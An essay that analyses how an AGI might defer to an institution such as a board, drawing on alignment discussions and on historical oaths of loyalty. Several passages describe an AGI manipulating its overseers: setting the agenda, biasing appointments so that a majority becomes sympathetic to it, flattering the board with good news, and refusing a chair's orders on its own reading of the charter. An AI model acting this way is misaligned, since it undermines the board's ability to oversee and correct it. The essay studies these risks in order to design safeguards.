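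Suppose the board is about to vote on whether to end a project. The AGI has prepared a financial report and a safety report, and it can predict that the members will vote five to two to continue if they read the financial report first, but four to three to stop if they read the safety report first. It has to send one of them first, and even if it wants to leave the decision to the board, that goal doesn't determine which one.

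Byrnes is not reassured about AGI by the fact that humans manage to be helpful with the same confused ideas. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but if he were calculating lunar trajectories at NASA, he would use a better model. An AGI might likewise keep its intuitions about free will but plan with a more accurate model of people, in which case its wish not to manipulate them would have no effect on its plans. He also observes that people who become good at influencing others rarely call it manipulation, preferring words such as "inspiration" and "charismatic leadership".

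Some readers thought Byrnes had given up too much. One pointed out that deception can be explained without a theory of free will. One party makes false or partial statements that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the second party acts on those beliefs in a way that suits the first. Another reader argued that control theory, which engineers use to design thermostats and similar devices, gives a respectable sense in which a system aims at something. Byrnes accepted that well-defined concepts can overlap with intuitive ones, but he knows of none that separates good advice from manipulation in general.

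Replying in the comments on the same post, John Wentworth gives a reason to think such a concept exists. A general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into subproblems, and it may give each to a part of itself. A part working on one subgoal could often do better by taking over the parts working on others. If the parts did this all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated. Any working general intelligence must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth suspects that there is one natural way to do this and that people already use it without being able to describe it.

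Byrnes answered with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater, but the only quick method would shrink it. While working on the subgoal of drying the sweater, the person keeps the larger goal of looking nice at the back of their mind. Byrnes doesn't think this involves separate modules respecting each other's boundaries. The only lesson he draws for AI is that it should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind in the same way. Wentworth objected that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for, and Byrnes replied that they notice the failure later and learn from it.

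Wentworth admits that his argument leaves the concept undefined. It also concerns the parts of one mind, and an AGI could keep its own parts in order without having similar scruples about people. Still, companies divide up work in much the same way. A finance department that rewrote the safety team's objectives whenever they cost money would soon make the company unmanageable. An AGI that understood organisations would therefore have a practical idea of staying within one's remit that doesn't depend on free will.

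Another advantage of an office is that a board's decision is valid if the right people followed the right procedure, which an AGI could check even if it thought of the members as predictable machinery. With Alice alone, the AGI would have to judge whether the decision came from her in the right way, which leads back to the puzzle about free will. The board's procedure would still have to exclude improper influence, or a vote by seven deceived people would count. But a charter can replace a general ban on manipulation with narrower rules: no false statements to members, no private approaches before a vote, and a fixed order for reports. Such rules would miss some manipulation, but the AGI would not have to abandon them when it learned more about psychology.

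Before the AGI first learns to defer, designers could also teach it that boards are conventions and that their members are fairly predictable, so that neither fact could cause a crisis later. They could then test whether it still defers to a board whose votes it can forecast. This would not protect against conclusions nobody has thought of. Byrnes believes that an AGI's ontology could change severely just by thinking hard about philosophy.

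### The institution itself changes

An AGI whose deference predictor had none of these faults would still follow the board, however the board changed. Suppose a decision needs four votes out of seven and a quorum of five. The members find this slow, so they amend the charter to let a majority of those present decide. A year later they reduce the quorum to three, so two votes can now direct the AGI. After another year they allow the chair to name a substitute for any absent member, and Ben and one ally can run the company's AGI between them. Each amendment passed by the proper procedure and had a sensible purpose, but the resulting board is very different from the one the designers had in mind.

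The board can change just as much while its charter stays the same. People who share an interest may win the seats one at a time, so that no single appointment looks like a takeover. The members might leave everything to Ben, and the staff might become loyal to him personally, as some armies have to their commanders. An AGI that learned about the board by watching people would learn to regard these changes as normal.

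The AGI could cause such changes itself. Byrnes warns that AIs that seek approval will turn to sycophancy if they want it immediately and to brainwashing if they want it eventually, and this applies to boards too. An AGI that wanted the board to be pleased at every meeting would learn to bring good news and describe failures gently. The members would keep their formal powers but use them on the basis of bad information. An AGI that wanted the board to be pleased in ten years would have a reason to care who was on it by then. If the company asked it to draw up a shortlist for Alice's seat, it could favour candidates who were easy to please.

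It might do this without planning to. In "Notes on technical alignment", Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about an AGI that wants to respect social norms but also wants something else. The pessimist fears that the AGI will gradually shift the norms towards what it wants without intending to, since human culture has drifted with hardly any forethought. The optimist replies that a single AGI can look ahead, so it should notice the pattern and object to it because it cares about norms. Byrnes concludes that the danger is real but not inevitable, and depends on the balance between the two motives.

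A committee seems likely to resist such influence better than one person. Suppose the AGI has the same chance of persuading any given person, and that the committee's members decide independently.

| Chance of persuading one person | Chance of persuading at least four of seven |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

Persuading a majority of a board is much harder than persuading one person if the AGI usually fails with individuals, but easier if it usually succeeds. The Marquis de Condorcet published the same arithmetic in 1785 as an argument for juries. A majority of jurors is more reliable than any one of them if each is more likely than not to be right, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. A committee therefore protects well against a clumsy manipulator but very little against a superhuman one.

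The figures also apply to appointments. Suppose half of all suitable candidates would side with the AGI on some question, and its advice raises the chance that a sympathetic candidate gets any given seat from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of a sympathetic overseer rises by the same amount if the office has one seat. The chance of a sympathetic majority rises from 0.5 to 0.71 with seven seats, and to about 0.83 with 21. A slight bias that would be hard to detect in any one appointment therefore has more effect on a large board than on an office held by one person.

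In practice the members would influence one another's decisions. They might warn one another, and a member could compare what the AGI had told them with what Carla had heard. With staggered terms, the AGI would have to maintain its influence for years as new members joined who did not yet trust it. But a respected member who had been convinced could persuade several others.

A committee also has a weakness that one consistent person lacks. When Ben, Carla and Dev voted on whether to shut the AGI down, the answer depended on whether they voted on the conclusion or on the two premises. An AGI that drafted their agenda could get the result it preferred without deceiving anyone or changing their mind, so a ban on manipulating people would not cover this.

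Several of the remedies that Byrnes reviews would restrict the AGI's influence in general. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has proposed penalising an AI for any difference between people's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms calls this a stopgap and concedes that it would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Other proposals would have the AI supply information without aiming at any particular effect on what people want. Byrnes thinks this approach has considerable merit, but he doubts that an AGI could explain a difficult new idea without caring whether its listeners understood.

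Designers might instead try to keep the AGI bad at persuasion, which would keep it in the upper rows of the table. Byrnes has ideas about how to do this but expects a competent system to work out what it was missing.

Almost any conversation might change what Alice wants, but most ways to change a board go through a short list of formal acts: appointments, removals, amendments to the charter and the setting of agendas. The AGI could therefore care whether the board's members understood an experiment but be indifferent to who held the seats. Its designers could support that indifference by having people without access to the AGI handle all the preparation for those acts. This is an advantage of an office over a person, though nobody yet knows how to make a brain-like AGI indifferent in such a selective way. The AGI could also still influence those acts, because an honest report on a failed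 experiment could lead to Ben's removal from the board.

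## Oaths sworn to a crown or constitution instead of a ruler

Rulers die, and some have to be removed, so governments have long wanted soldiers and officials whose loyalty would outlast any one ruler. They can't build that loyalty into a person's brainstem, but they can ask people to swear to a crown or a constitution instead of a person. Events in England, Germany, the United States and Rome tested such loyalties, though the wording of an oath was seldom the only influence on what people did.

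### The crown and the king's person

When Edward II of England took his coronation oath in February 1308, he promised to uphold the laws that "the community of your realm shall determine". The leading barons already resented his favourite, Piers Gaveston, and that spring the Earl of Lincoln presented the king with a declaration (translated in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Trespass*). In it, the barons argued that people owe homage and allegiance more to the crown than to the king's person. They pointed out that nobody owes allegiance to an heir until the right to the crown has descended to him. The heir is the same man before and after, so the allegiance must depend on something besides the man. Having the AGI practise with Alice both in and out of office would rely on the same comparison.

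The barons used this premise to justify force. If the king stops being guided by reason, they argued, his subjects must restore him to the dignity of the crown, or they will break their oath to it. They can't restore him through the courts, because the only judges are the king's own, so they must constrain him.

The barons also accused Gaveston of making men swear an oath of allegiance to him as strict as the king's, and of using the crown's property to take its power for himself. If this was true, he had used the resources of an office to build a personal following. Edward sent him to Ireland, but by the summer of 1309 Lincoln was among the earls who welcomed him back, so he evidently did not regard the declaration as a settled judgement on Gaveston.

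In 1321 the magnates turned against the doctrine itself, accusing a later favourite, Hugh Despenser the younger, of teaching that subjects owe allegiance to the crown rather than the king's person and must therefore constrain a king who is inclined to do wrong. According to the Victorian historian William Stubbs, whose account All About History reproduces, they sentenced Despenser and his father to forfeiture and exile. A year later, after Edward defeated his baronial opponents in battle, the Statute of York declared that reforms they had forced on him in 1311 wrongfully limited royal power and injured the "estate of the crown". Within fourteen years, the barons had invoked the crown against the king, they had accused a favourite of doing the same, and the king had invoked it against the barons, and because the crown was not a person, it could not contradict any of them.

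Tudor lawyers developed the distinction further. In *The King's Two Bodies* (1957), the historian Ernst Kantorowicz describes a case from the 1560s about a lease that Edward VI had granted as a boy. The lawyers held that the lease was valid because a king has both a natural body, which can be young, sick or dying, and a body politic, which is never under age and never dies but passes to his successor. Kantorowicz traces this idea to medieval jurists, who had borrowed from theology.

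### Robert Calvin's land

The distinction between the king's two bodies became important in 1603, when James VI of Scotland also became king of England. Robert Calvin was born in Edinburgh in November 1605, and his guardians sued on his behalf for land in Shoreditch, near London. The defendants replied that Calvin was an alien and could not sue. They argued that subjects owe allegiance to the king's political capacity and that James had a separate one for each kingdom, so a child born into allegiance to the Scottish crown owed none to the English crown.

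In 1608, the Lord Chancellor and twelve judges rejected the argument that subjects owe allegiance to the crown rather than to the king's person. Sir Edward Coke, one of the judges, recorded their conclusion in *Calvin's Case*, his report of the decision. They concluded that allegiance is due to the king's natural person. The body politic, meaning the office of king, always accompanies that person, but allegiance is not due to it alone.

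Several of the judges' reasons concern things an office cannot do. A subject swears to a man, and the king swears to his subjects as a man. The body politic is invisible and has no soul, so it cannot do or receive homage. Plotting the king's death is treason against a subject's allegiance, and only the natural body can die. Coke adds that kings in general never die, but each individual king does, or there would be many kings at once. He gives the example of Constable, who was executed for treason after he pointed to a youth in a London street during Mary's reign and declared him to be Edward VI.

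Coke blamed the opposing view on the Despensers and did not mention the barons of 1308. In the text printed by the Ames Foundation, he calls it a "damnable and damned opinion" with three detestable consequences: subjects would have to remove a king who behaved unreasonably, do so by the sword, and govern when he failed to. The declaration of 1308 was milder, referring to restoring the king to his proper dignity, not to removing him, and to governing with him and in his support. Coke cites two parliaments that condemned the doctrine, one of which met in 1327, the year Edward II lost his throne.

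The judges chose the natural person, but they also held that James became king of England the moment Elizabeth died, so their rule would not have left anyone attached to a former ruler as the AGI might be attached to Alice. Two priests, Watson and Clerk, had argued that James was not fully king until his coronation, so that seizing him before then would not be treason. The judges answered that a coronation is only an ornament. Henry VI was not crowned until the eighth year of his reign, yet the courts had convicted people of treason against him before that. The law allowed no gap between one ruler and the next, as Hart's account of succession would lead one to expect.

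Designers could copy this arrangement by having the AGI defer to a human it could see and hear, but only while the charter made that person chair. Ben would gain the AGI's deference as soon as Alice lost it. This would settle succession but would not protect against a chair who abused the position. Coke rejected the doctrine because people had used it to justify resisting a king.

Deference to a natural person would also cause trouble if that person held two offices. Suppose Alice chaired a hospital trust as well as the company's board. An AGI that deferred to her personally might treat a decision she made for the hospital as an order to the company's laboratory. Joining two allegiances helped Calvin by letting him sue for his land. The historian Kathleen Commons describes the judgment as giving English subjects a legal status in which natural allegiance to the monarch brought protection.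 The AGI's designers, however, would have to keep Alice's two capacities apart.

### The king against the king

The opposite view returned in 1642. Charles I had refused to consent to an ordinance that gave Parliament control of the militia, and on 27 May he forbade the militia to muster under it. Parliament answered on 6 June with the *Declaration of the Houses in Defence of the Militia Ordinance*. It accepted that the king is the source of justice and protection, but argued that he provides these through his courts and ministers. It concluded that the ministers must do their duty "though the King in his own person should forbid them", and that a judgment given against his will is still the king's judgment.

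The Houses then applied this to themselves, arguing that Parliament, as the highest court, could declare the king's royal pleasure with more authority than he could. They told constables to raise troops under the ordinance and warned that anyone who obeyed Charles's contrary commands might be punished. Kantorowicz describes how Parliament summoned armies in the name of the king's body politic to fight his natural body.

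In 1308 the barons had no standing body that could speak for the crown. Parliament under Charles I had a membership, a procedure and centuries of practice, but it was also one side in the dispute. A statute normally needed the king's consent, so the Houses had to call their measure an ordinance and argue from necessity. Men who had sworn allegiance fought on both sides in the civil war that followed. Their oath to the crown didn't settle which side to join, because both Charles and Parliament claimed the crown's authority.

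An officer's conduct may reveal little about his loyalty. Sir John Hotham held Hull, a port with a large store of arms, for Parliament and refused to let the king in. An observer might have concluded that he was loyal to the crown as Parliament understood it, but Parliament later executed him for plotting to hand Hull over to the king.

Separating the crown from its holder did not save the crown either. In 1649, the remaining members of the House of Commons set up a court that condemned Charles to death. They then abolished the office of king. A subject who had supported Parliament out of loyalty to the crown would have seen his own side abolish it. An AGI attached to a board could similarly help one faction defend the board's authority, then find that the faction meant to close the board down.

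### Germany's military oath

German soldiers traditionally swore allegiance to the Kaiser. The oath changed three times between his abdication in 1918 and August 1934, and the army of today's Federal Republic has another. The wording of the oath to the constitution comes from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and the wording of the short-lived oath to people and country comes from the Jewish Virtual Library's *Adolf Hitler*.

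| Period | Object of loyalty or service | Promise of obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Before the republic | The Kaiser | To the Kaiser |
| 1919–1933 | The constitution | To the President and superiors |
| Late 1933 to August 1934 | People and country | None in the oath |
| From 2 August 1934 | Adolf Hitler, by name | To Hitler, unconditionally |
| Today | The Federal Republic | None in the oath |

The republic's leaders saw the army as a possible threat because many of its senior officers disliked the new state. They hoped an oath to the constitution would bring legitimacy and security. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *German Military Oaths* describes many career soldiers as troubled by swearing to a constitution. Soldiers had sworn for generations to a monarch, a visible person with a history.

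Soldiers of the republic also promised to obey the President. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Reichswehr Swears an Oath of Allegiance to Adolf Hitler*, the constitution put the armed forces under him. From 1925 the President was Paul von Hindenburg, a field marshal and the country's most famous soldier, so his orders came from both the proper office and a man soldiers already admired. No one could tell from their obedience which of these mattered, just as no one could tell from the AGI's obedience to Alice.

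A law passed on 1 August 1934 merged Hindenburg's office with Hitler's position as chancellor. Hindenburg died the next day, and the armed forces swore unconditional obedience to Hitler that same day. The Jewish Virtual Library stresses that they swore to him personally and not to the office of head of state.

Accounts differ about who was responsible for the oath. German History in Documents and Images says Hitler made the army swear it. The Holocaust Encyclopedia attributes it to the army's leaders, who wanted to win his favour and control how the army joined the Nazi state. It cites a letter in which Hitler thanked the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, for the oath. The letter fits that account but doesn't prove it, since Hitler might have thanked Blomberg even if he had asked for the oath himself. Historians have generally accepted that Blomberg and his ministry initiated it.

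Sources also disagree about when the oath became law. The Holocaust Encyclopedia gives July 1935, but prosecutors at Nuremberg used as evidence the Reich Law Gazette's *Law regarding the swearing in of officials and Soldiers* (1934), dated 20 August 1934. The earlier date is more convincing because it comes from the law itself. Soldiers had already sworn the new oath eighteen days before that law.

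State officials swore a milder oath than soldiers did. In 1919, officials had sworn to be loyal to the constitution, obey the law and perform their duties conscientiously. Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Oaths of Loyalty for All State Officials* shows that the oath of August 1934 replaced loyalty to the constitution with loyalty to Hitler but kept the other two promises. Many people at the time could read this as a sign that Hitler would act within the law. The soldiers' oath did not allow that reading, because nothing in it limited their obedience.

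The change of wording probably mattered less than it seems. Under the old oath, soldiers would still have promised to obey the President, whose powers Hitler had just taken over. An officer could have objected that this was unconstitutional, since the Enabling Act of 1933, which Hitler's government relied on for its laws, was supposed to leave the President's rights alone. But the military oath had already dropped the constitution in 1933, and the officer corps had accepted that.

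The Holocaust Encyclopedia reports that many potential resisters in the officer corps described a conflict of honour between breaking their oath to Hitler and remaining dutiful soldiers, "honestly for some, conveniently for others". The conspirators who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 thought that his death would release soldiers from their oath and make it easier for others to join them. His death would not have released soldiers from an oath to his office, because someone else would have inherited it.

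Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, who commanded the German forces in the west, had been in contact with the conspirators but refused to act once he learned that Hitler was alive. His oath may have influenced him, but so may the danger and the money he had received from Hitler. The historian Norman Goda has documented Hitler's secret payments to senior officers, including 250,000 Reichsmarks to Kluge for his sixtieth birthday in 1942. Other officers had sworn the same oath and joined the plot anyway.

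Ordinary soldiers had more obvious reasons to obey than the oath. Military courts sentenced over 15,000 deserters to death, and at least 250 Jehovah's Witnesses died after refusing the oath or military service. We therefore can't tell from the army's obedience how much the oath itself contributed.

German soldiers today swear to loyally serve the Federal Republic and bravely defend the rights and freedom of the German people. Federal civil servants swear to uphold the constitution and the laws and to conscientiously carry out their duties. Neither oath mentions an officeholder. Soldiers must still obey their superiors, but that duty comes from a statute and does not cover criminal orders.

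### The President in American oaths

In the United States, military officers and federal civil servants swear to support and defend the Constitution, to bear it "true faith and allegiance", and to perform the duties of their office faithfully. Their oath doesn't mention the President. Enlisted soldiers make the same promises to the Constitution, but also promise to obey the President and the officers appointed over them, according to regulations and the military's code of justice.

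The enlisted oath refers to the President by title, so a soldier who swore it under one president doesn't need to swear again when another takes office. In this respect it is like the German oath of 1919 and unlike the one of 1934. A promise to obey a person can therefore be compatible with loyalty to an office, if the promise identifies the person by office and limits the obedience. Designers could model a deference drive on the officers' oath, so that it attached only to the charter and left the AGI to work out whose orders counted, or on the enlisted oath, so that it also attached to whoever currently chaired the board.

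The Civil War is a poor test of the two oaths. Around 300 of the regular army's roughly 1,100 officers left to join the Confederacy in 1861, while very few enlisted men did. But officers at that time also promised to obey the President, a promise Congress didn't drop from their oath until 1862. Officers could also resign, whereas enlisted men had to desert, and many of the enlisted men were immigrants with no ties to the South.

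The officers who left had all sworn allegiance to the United States. Robert E. Lee resigned because he would not fight against Virginia, where his family and friends lived. His case suggests an oath to something abstract may fail against older ties to people and places. The AGI would have no home state, but it could have years of experience with Alice before it understood the board.

### Roman soldiers and the promise of land

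Roman soldiers swore to follow their commander, who normally held his command through an elected office. In the traditional account of the Republic's fall, this loyalty became personal after 107 BC, when the general Gaius Marius recruited men who owned no property. The Senate gave them no regular pension, and only a successful general could get them land, so they followed their generals, even against Rome.

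Sulla's march on Rome in 88 BC is the first major example. He was about to lead an army against Mithridates, the king of Pontus, when his opponents transferred the command to Marius. According to the ancient historian Appian, Sulla's soldiers feared Marius would take other men to this profitable war. They followed Sulla to Rome, though all but one of his senior officers refused. Sulla later won a second civil war and settled tens of thousands of veterans on land in Italy, much of it confiscated from his enemies.

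Many historians now doubt parts of this account. In a 1962 article on the army and the land, Peter Brunt took the soldiers' need for land seriously but did not think it bound them securely to their generals, whom they often deserted. François Cadiou argued in 2018 that the evidence for an army of poor volunteers is thin and that Rome kept conscripting men who owned property. If he is right, many soldiers had farms to return to and depended less on a general's promises.

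Robert Morstein-Marx offers a different explanation for the events of 88 BC, which is that Sulla's soldiers might have followed him because they thought he was the rightful commander. Sulla was a serving consul, one of the two annually elected heads of the state, and he had received his command lawfully. His opponents took it from him through a vote held amid violence. The next year the Senate removed another consul, Cinna, from office. He went to an army he had not previously led, told the soldiers that the Senate had robbed the people of their right to choose a consul, and won them over.

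That appeal is weaker evidence of respect for an office than it looks, because another ancient writer, Velleius, reports that Cinna also tempted the soldiers with money. Cinna's own men killed him in 84 BC, so neither the money nor the consulship gave him lasting control of his troops. Sulla was the lawful consul, a familiar commander and the likely source of plunder, so his soldiers' obedience doesn't show which of these they were following.

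In AD 6 Augustus, the first emperor, set up a military treasury to pay soldiers when they retired, using his own money and new taxes. Veterans no longer needed their general to find them land, which removed one reason to follow him against the state. But the treasury was part of a system Augustus controlled, and soldiers now swore loyalty to the emperor. They depended on him for their reward instead of on their generals, but this didn't make them loyal to the institutions of the Republic.

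### Experiments on honesty oaths

Experiments can separate the effect of an oath from everything else that was happening, which historical cases can't, but most experiments on oaths test honesty about small sums of money. In the largest, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths that 44 researchers had helped to propose and select. The 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Some took one of the oaths first and others took none.

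Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, though the experts' predictions were more accurate. Anyone writing an oath should therefore test its wording instead of trusting their own judgement.

Professions already use oaths, such as the one Dutch bankers swear, but IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) notes that earlier studies had produced mixed results. One of the best-known findings in this area came from a 2012 paper, which reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards. The effect did not appear in larger experiments, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other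 researchers found signs that data in one of the studies had been fabricated.

The experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues therefore provides much better evidence that an oath can change behavior. But the participants promised to be honest in a task they were about to do, not to obey anyone, and nobody replaced one authority with another. The experiment can't show whether an oath to an office would still affect behavior after ten years, or during a conflict between the office and a trusted holder.

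### Why a drive is not an oath

A recruit who swears to defend a constitution already knows roughly what a constitution is. She also has reasons to keep her word. She may take pride in being honest, fear punishment, or dread what her comrades would think of her. The oath ties these motives to the constitution, but it doesn't have to create them or teach her what a constitution is.

A well-worded oath shows what an oath can do after a mind has solved the grounding problem, but it doesn't solve that problem for a programmer writing a deference drive, who starts without a solution.

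This suggests that designers might use an oath later in training. Suppose an AGI with something like Byrnes's Approval Reward had come to take pride in keeping its promises. Once it understood boards and charters, it could promise to defer to whoever held office under the charter. The promise would identify the board in words, so the designers wouldn't have to search the world-model for the right concept. No one has tried this, and it relies on a stable pride in honesty, which Byrnes does not know how to produce reliably. The AGI would also need some other reason to accept correction before it made the promise. Even the best of the honesty oaths left about half the evasion in place.

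The social side of an oath would be harder to reproduce. Soldiers usually swear together, and each knows that the others heard him. An AGI might work alone or among copies of itself. Copies that had learned the same attachment to Alice would be poor witnesses to a promise to the board. Concern for its reputation might not keep the AGI to its promise either, since an AGI that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would have little reason to care whether people trusted it.

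An AGI need not start with a rival loyalty if the drive is set before other motives develop. Germany's career officers had sworn to the Kaiser before the republic asked them to swear to a constitution, and Lee was a Virginian before he was an American officer. But the AGI would lose this advantage if the drive attached to Alice before the AGI understood the board, because Alice would then hold its earlier loyalty, as the Kaiser held the officers'.

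The clearest lesson from history that doesn't depend on honour or comrades is that rewards can draw loyalty to whoever delivers them. The barons accused Gaveston of using the crown's property to gain power for himself, Roman generals promised their soldiers land, and Hitler paid his field marshals. None of these cases proves that the reward alone produced the loyalty. But as with Byrnes's reward button, the danger is greater for an AGI with few competing motives. If Alice personally approved every successful task, the AGI could come to value her approval instead of the board's.

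Augustus's treasury suggests a partial remedy. The board could send its verdicts through a channel that worked the same way whoever was chair, so that no single member could claim credit for them. But Roman soldiers' loyalty moved to the emperor along with control of their rewards, and the AGI's loyalty might move to the engineer who maintained the channel.

The German case also shows how quickly people who control the wording of an oath can change its object. The defence ministry gave soldiers new words to repeat, without having to persuade them that Hitler deserved more loyalty than the constitution. If the target of an AGI's deference drive were a line of code or a stored key, whoever could edit it could redirect the AGI's deference in the same way. Some Jehovah's Witnesses had a prior loyalty that the ministry could not rewrite, so they refused to swear to Hitler and died for it. An AGI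 whose only reason to defer was the edited drive would have no such reason to refuse.

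## Who decides whether an order belongs to the office

In his second year as chair, Ben tells the AGI to copy the company's research data to a laboratory abroad before midnight. The charter requires five votes for such a transfer, and the board hasn't voted. Ben says a flood is threatening the building that holds the only copies, and that the charter lets the chair act alone in an emergency. The AGI thinks the emergency clause covers only shutdowns.

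If the AGI never judged such questions, it would send the data whatever the charter said. In practice it would serve Ben, however carefully its designers had bound its drive to the office. If it judged freely, it would defer to its own reading of the charter, and the board would control it only when the board read the charter the same way.

A brain-like AGI's reading of the charter could be biased by its dislike of an order. If unwelcome thoughts give way to others, as Byrnes proposes, the AGI might keep rereading the charter until it found a clause that excused it from obeying, and then stop looking. People do this too, which is one reason judges don't hear cases in which they have an interest.

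### How armies divide the judgement

An army needs its soldiers to obey orders quickly but refuse unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier on trial for something he did under orders has a defence unless he knew the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

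These rules favour obedience in doubtful cases. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence if its illegality wasn't obvious, but one who refuses an order is safe only if a court later agrees that it was unlawful.

The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court denies soldiers the defence of superior orders when an order was "manifestly unlawful". An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of such an order in 1958, after border police had shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew they hadn't heard about. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality of such an order is as visible as a black flag flying above it.

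An order that exceeds the powers of an office is rarely obviously wrong. Copying data to another laboratory, for example, is an ordinary act that is forbidden here only by a clause about votes. An AGI that refused only what any decent person would recognise as a crime would therefore obey most orders that abuse the chair's powers.

Soldiers who apply a stricter test risk punishment. In 1995 Michael New, a US Army specialist, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a peacekeeping mission to Macedonia because he believed the order was unlawful and unconstitutional. A court-martial convicted him and gave him a bad-conduct discharge. In 2001 the highest military court upheld the conviction and held that the judge decides whether an order is lawful. New may well have been loyal to the Constitution as he read it. The army could tolerate his refusal because other soldiers went without him. But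 if a company ran a thousand copies of one AGI, they might all misread the charter in the same way.

### The dispute over the 2025 video

In November 2025, six Democratic members of the US Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a video addressed to people now serving in them. Citing the oath to the Constitution, they said that service members and intelligence officers could, and must, refuse illegal orders. President Trump accused them of sedition. On 5 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and moved to reduce his retired rank and pay.

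Kelly sued and has so far been winning. Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly's punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026) reports that a grand jury declined to indict the six lawmakers in February, and that Judge Richard Leon then blocked Kelly's punishment while his lawsuit continued. Leon found that Kelly was likely to succeed in his claim that the Pentagon had violated his right to free speech, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 7 May two of the three judges were sceptical of its case while the third seemed somewhat sympathetic, according to Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026). On 14 September the injunction was still in force and the appeal unresolved, according to RadarOnline's *Pete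 Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

The rule was hardly in dispute at the hearing, where two judges pointed out that the service academies teach it, but it is hard to apply. The lawmakers did not name a particular order, and one critic complained that the video oversimplified an area of law in which soldiers run real personal risks.

The government argued that Kelly had meant to encourage disobedience to lawful orders. Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said* reports that the government's lawyer conceded Kelly had never said this. When a judge asked how anyone could know what Kelly intended, the lawyer answered that Hegseth had inferred it from a pattern of public statements. Hegseth was thus interpreting a remark about the limits of military authority while holding much of that authority himself. Ben would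 be in a similar position at the company if he could decide whether a colleague's reminder about the charter was insubordination.

The case probably won't settle who decides whether an order is lawful, because Leon's ruling concerns what a retired officer may say. People on active duty have less protection. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of an army captain who had refused to train Special Forces medics and publicly criticised the Vietnam War. A serving soldier who followed Kelly's advice would still have to persuade a court that the order was unlawful.

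### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, a US Air Force officer training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The air force took him off the course. It argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering told a board of inquiry that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The air force discharged him in 1975.

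A missile crew can check whether an order is authentic. The president identifies himself with codes on a card he carries, and the crew compares the codes in the launch message with others locked in a safe beside them. At least two officers must then turn their keys together. These precautions guard against a forged order or a rogue officer, but they would not stop an order from a president who was drunk or deluded. Similarly, a signature on Ben's order could prove that it came from the chair, but not that the chair had the power to give it.

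Hering's question also combined two separate problems, whether the president is sane and whether the order is lawful. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and cabinet declare a president unfit, but a crew might have only minutes to act. A charter could similarly let the other board members suspend Ben if he became ill, so the AGI wouldn't have to diagnose him.

The air force had good reasons for its answer. A crew underground knows very little about what is happening in Washington. Missiles that needed each crew's approval would also deter an enemy less, and majors could veto the decisions of an elected president. But these are reasons for giving the judgement to somebody better informed, not for leaving it out. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said that if a president gave him an illegal order, he would tell the president so and they would look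 for lawful options.

An AGI that read all the company's minutes and contracts would be closer to Hyten's position than to Hering's. It could hardly cite ignorance as a reason for saying nothing to Ben, but knowing more wouldn't make its motives more trustworthy.

### Three ways to answer Ben

The AGI could obey Ben, refuse based on its own reading of the charter, or pause and refer the order to a second body. Suppose that body is a panel of three retired judges that the charter appoints to settle disputes about the board's powers.

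| Policy | If the AGI is right that the charter forbids the order | If the AGI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The data leave without the board's consent | The data are safe, and the AGI's mistake does no harm |
| Refuse | The board keeps its power over transfers | The flood may destroy the data, and the AGI has overruled a lawful order |
| Pause and refer | The panel stops the transfer, unless it also makes a mistake | The panel allows the transfer, perhaps after midnight |

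The AGI can also make the opposite mistake and treat a forbidden order as lawful. It would then obey under all three policies, because it would see nothing to refuse or refer.

How often each policy goes wrong depends partly on how many orders are forbidden. Suppose Ben gives 2,000 orders over several years, 20 of them forbidden, and the AGI classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will object to 19 of the forbidden orders and to 99 of the 1,980 lawful ones, so 84 percent of its objections will be mistaken. Suppose the panel is also right 95 percent of the time and errs independently of the AGI.

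| Policy | Forbidden orders carried out | Lawful orders blocked | Orders delayed for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Pause and refer | 2 | 5 | 118 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why armies presume that orders are lawful. When nearly all orders are lawful, even a careful reader's objections will mostly be wrong. The "manifestly unlawful" standard is a compromise between the first two policies. An AGI that refused only the obvious cases might stop 10 of the 20 forbidden orders and block 2 lawful ones.

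Referral works best when delay does little harm and the panel is independent. If the judges relied on the AGI's summary of the charter and the flood, they would tend to repeat the AGI's mistakes, so Ben would need to put his own case to them. Their rulings could also serve as ground truth for the deference predictor. An AGI that refused the order without referring it might never find out that it had misread the charter.

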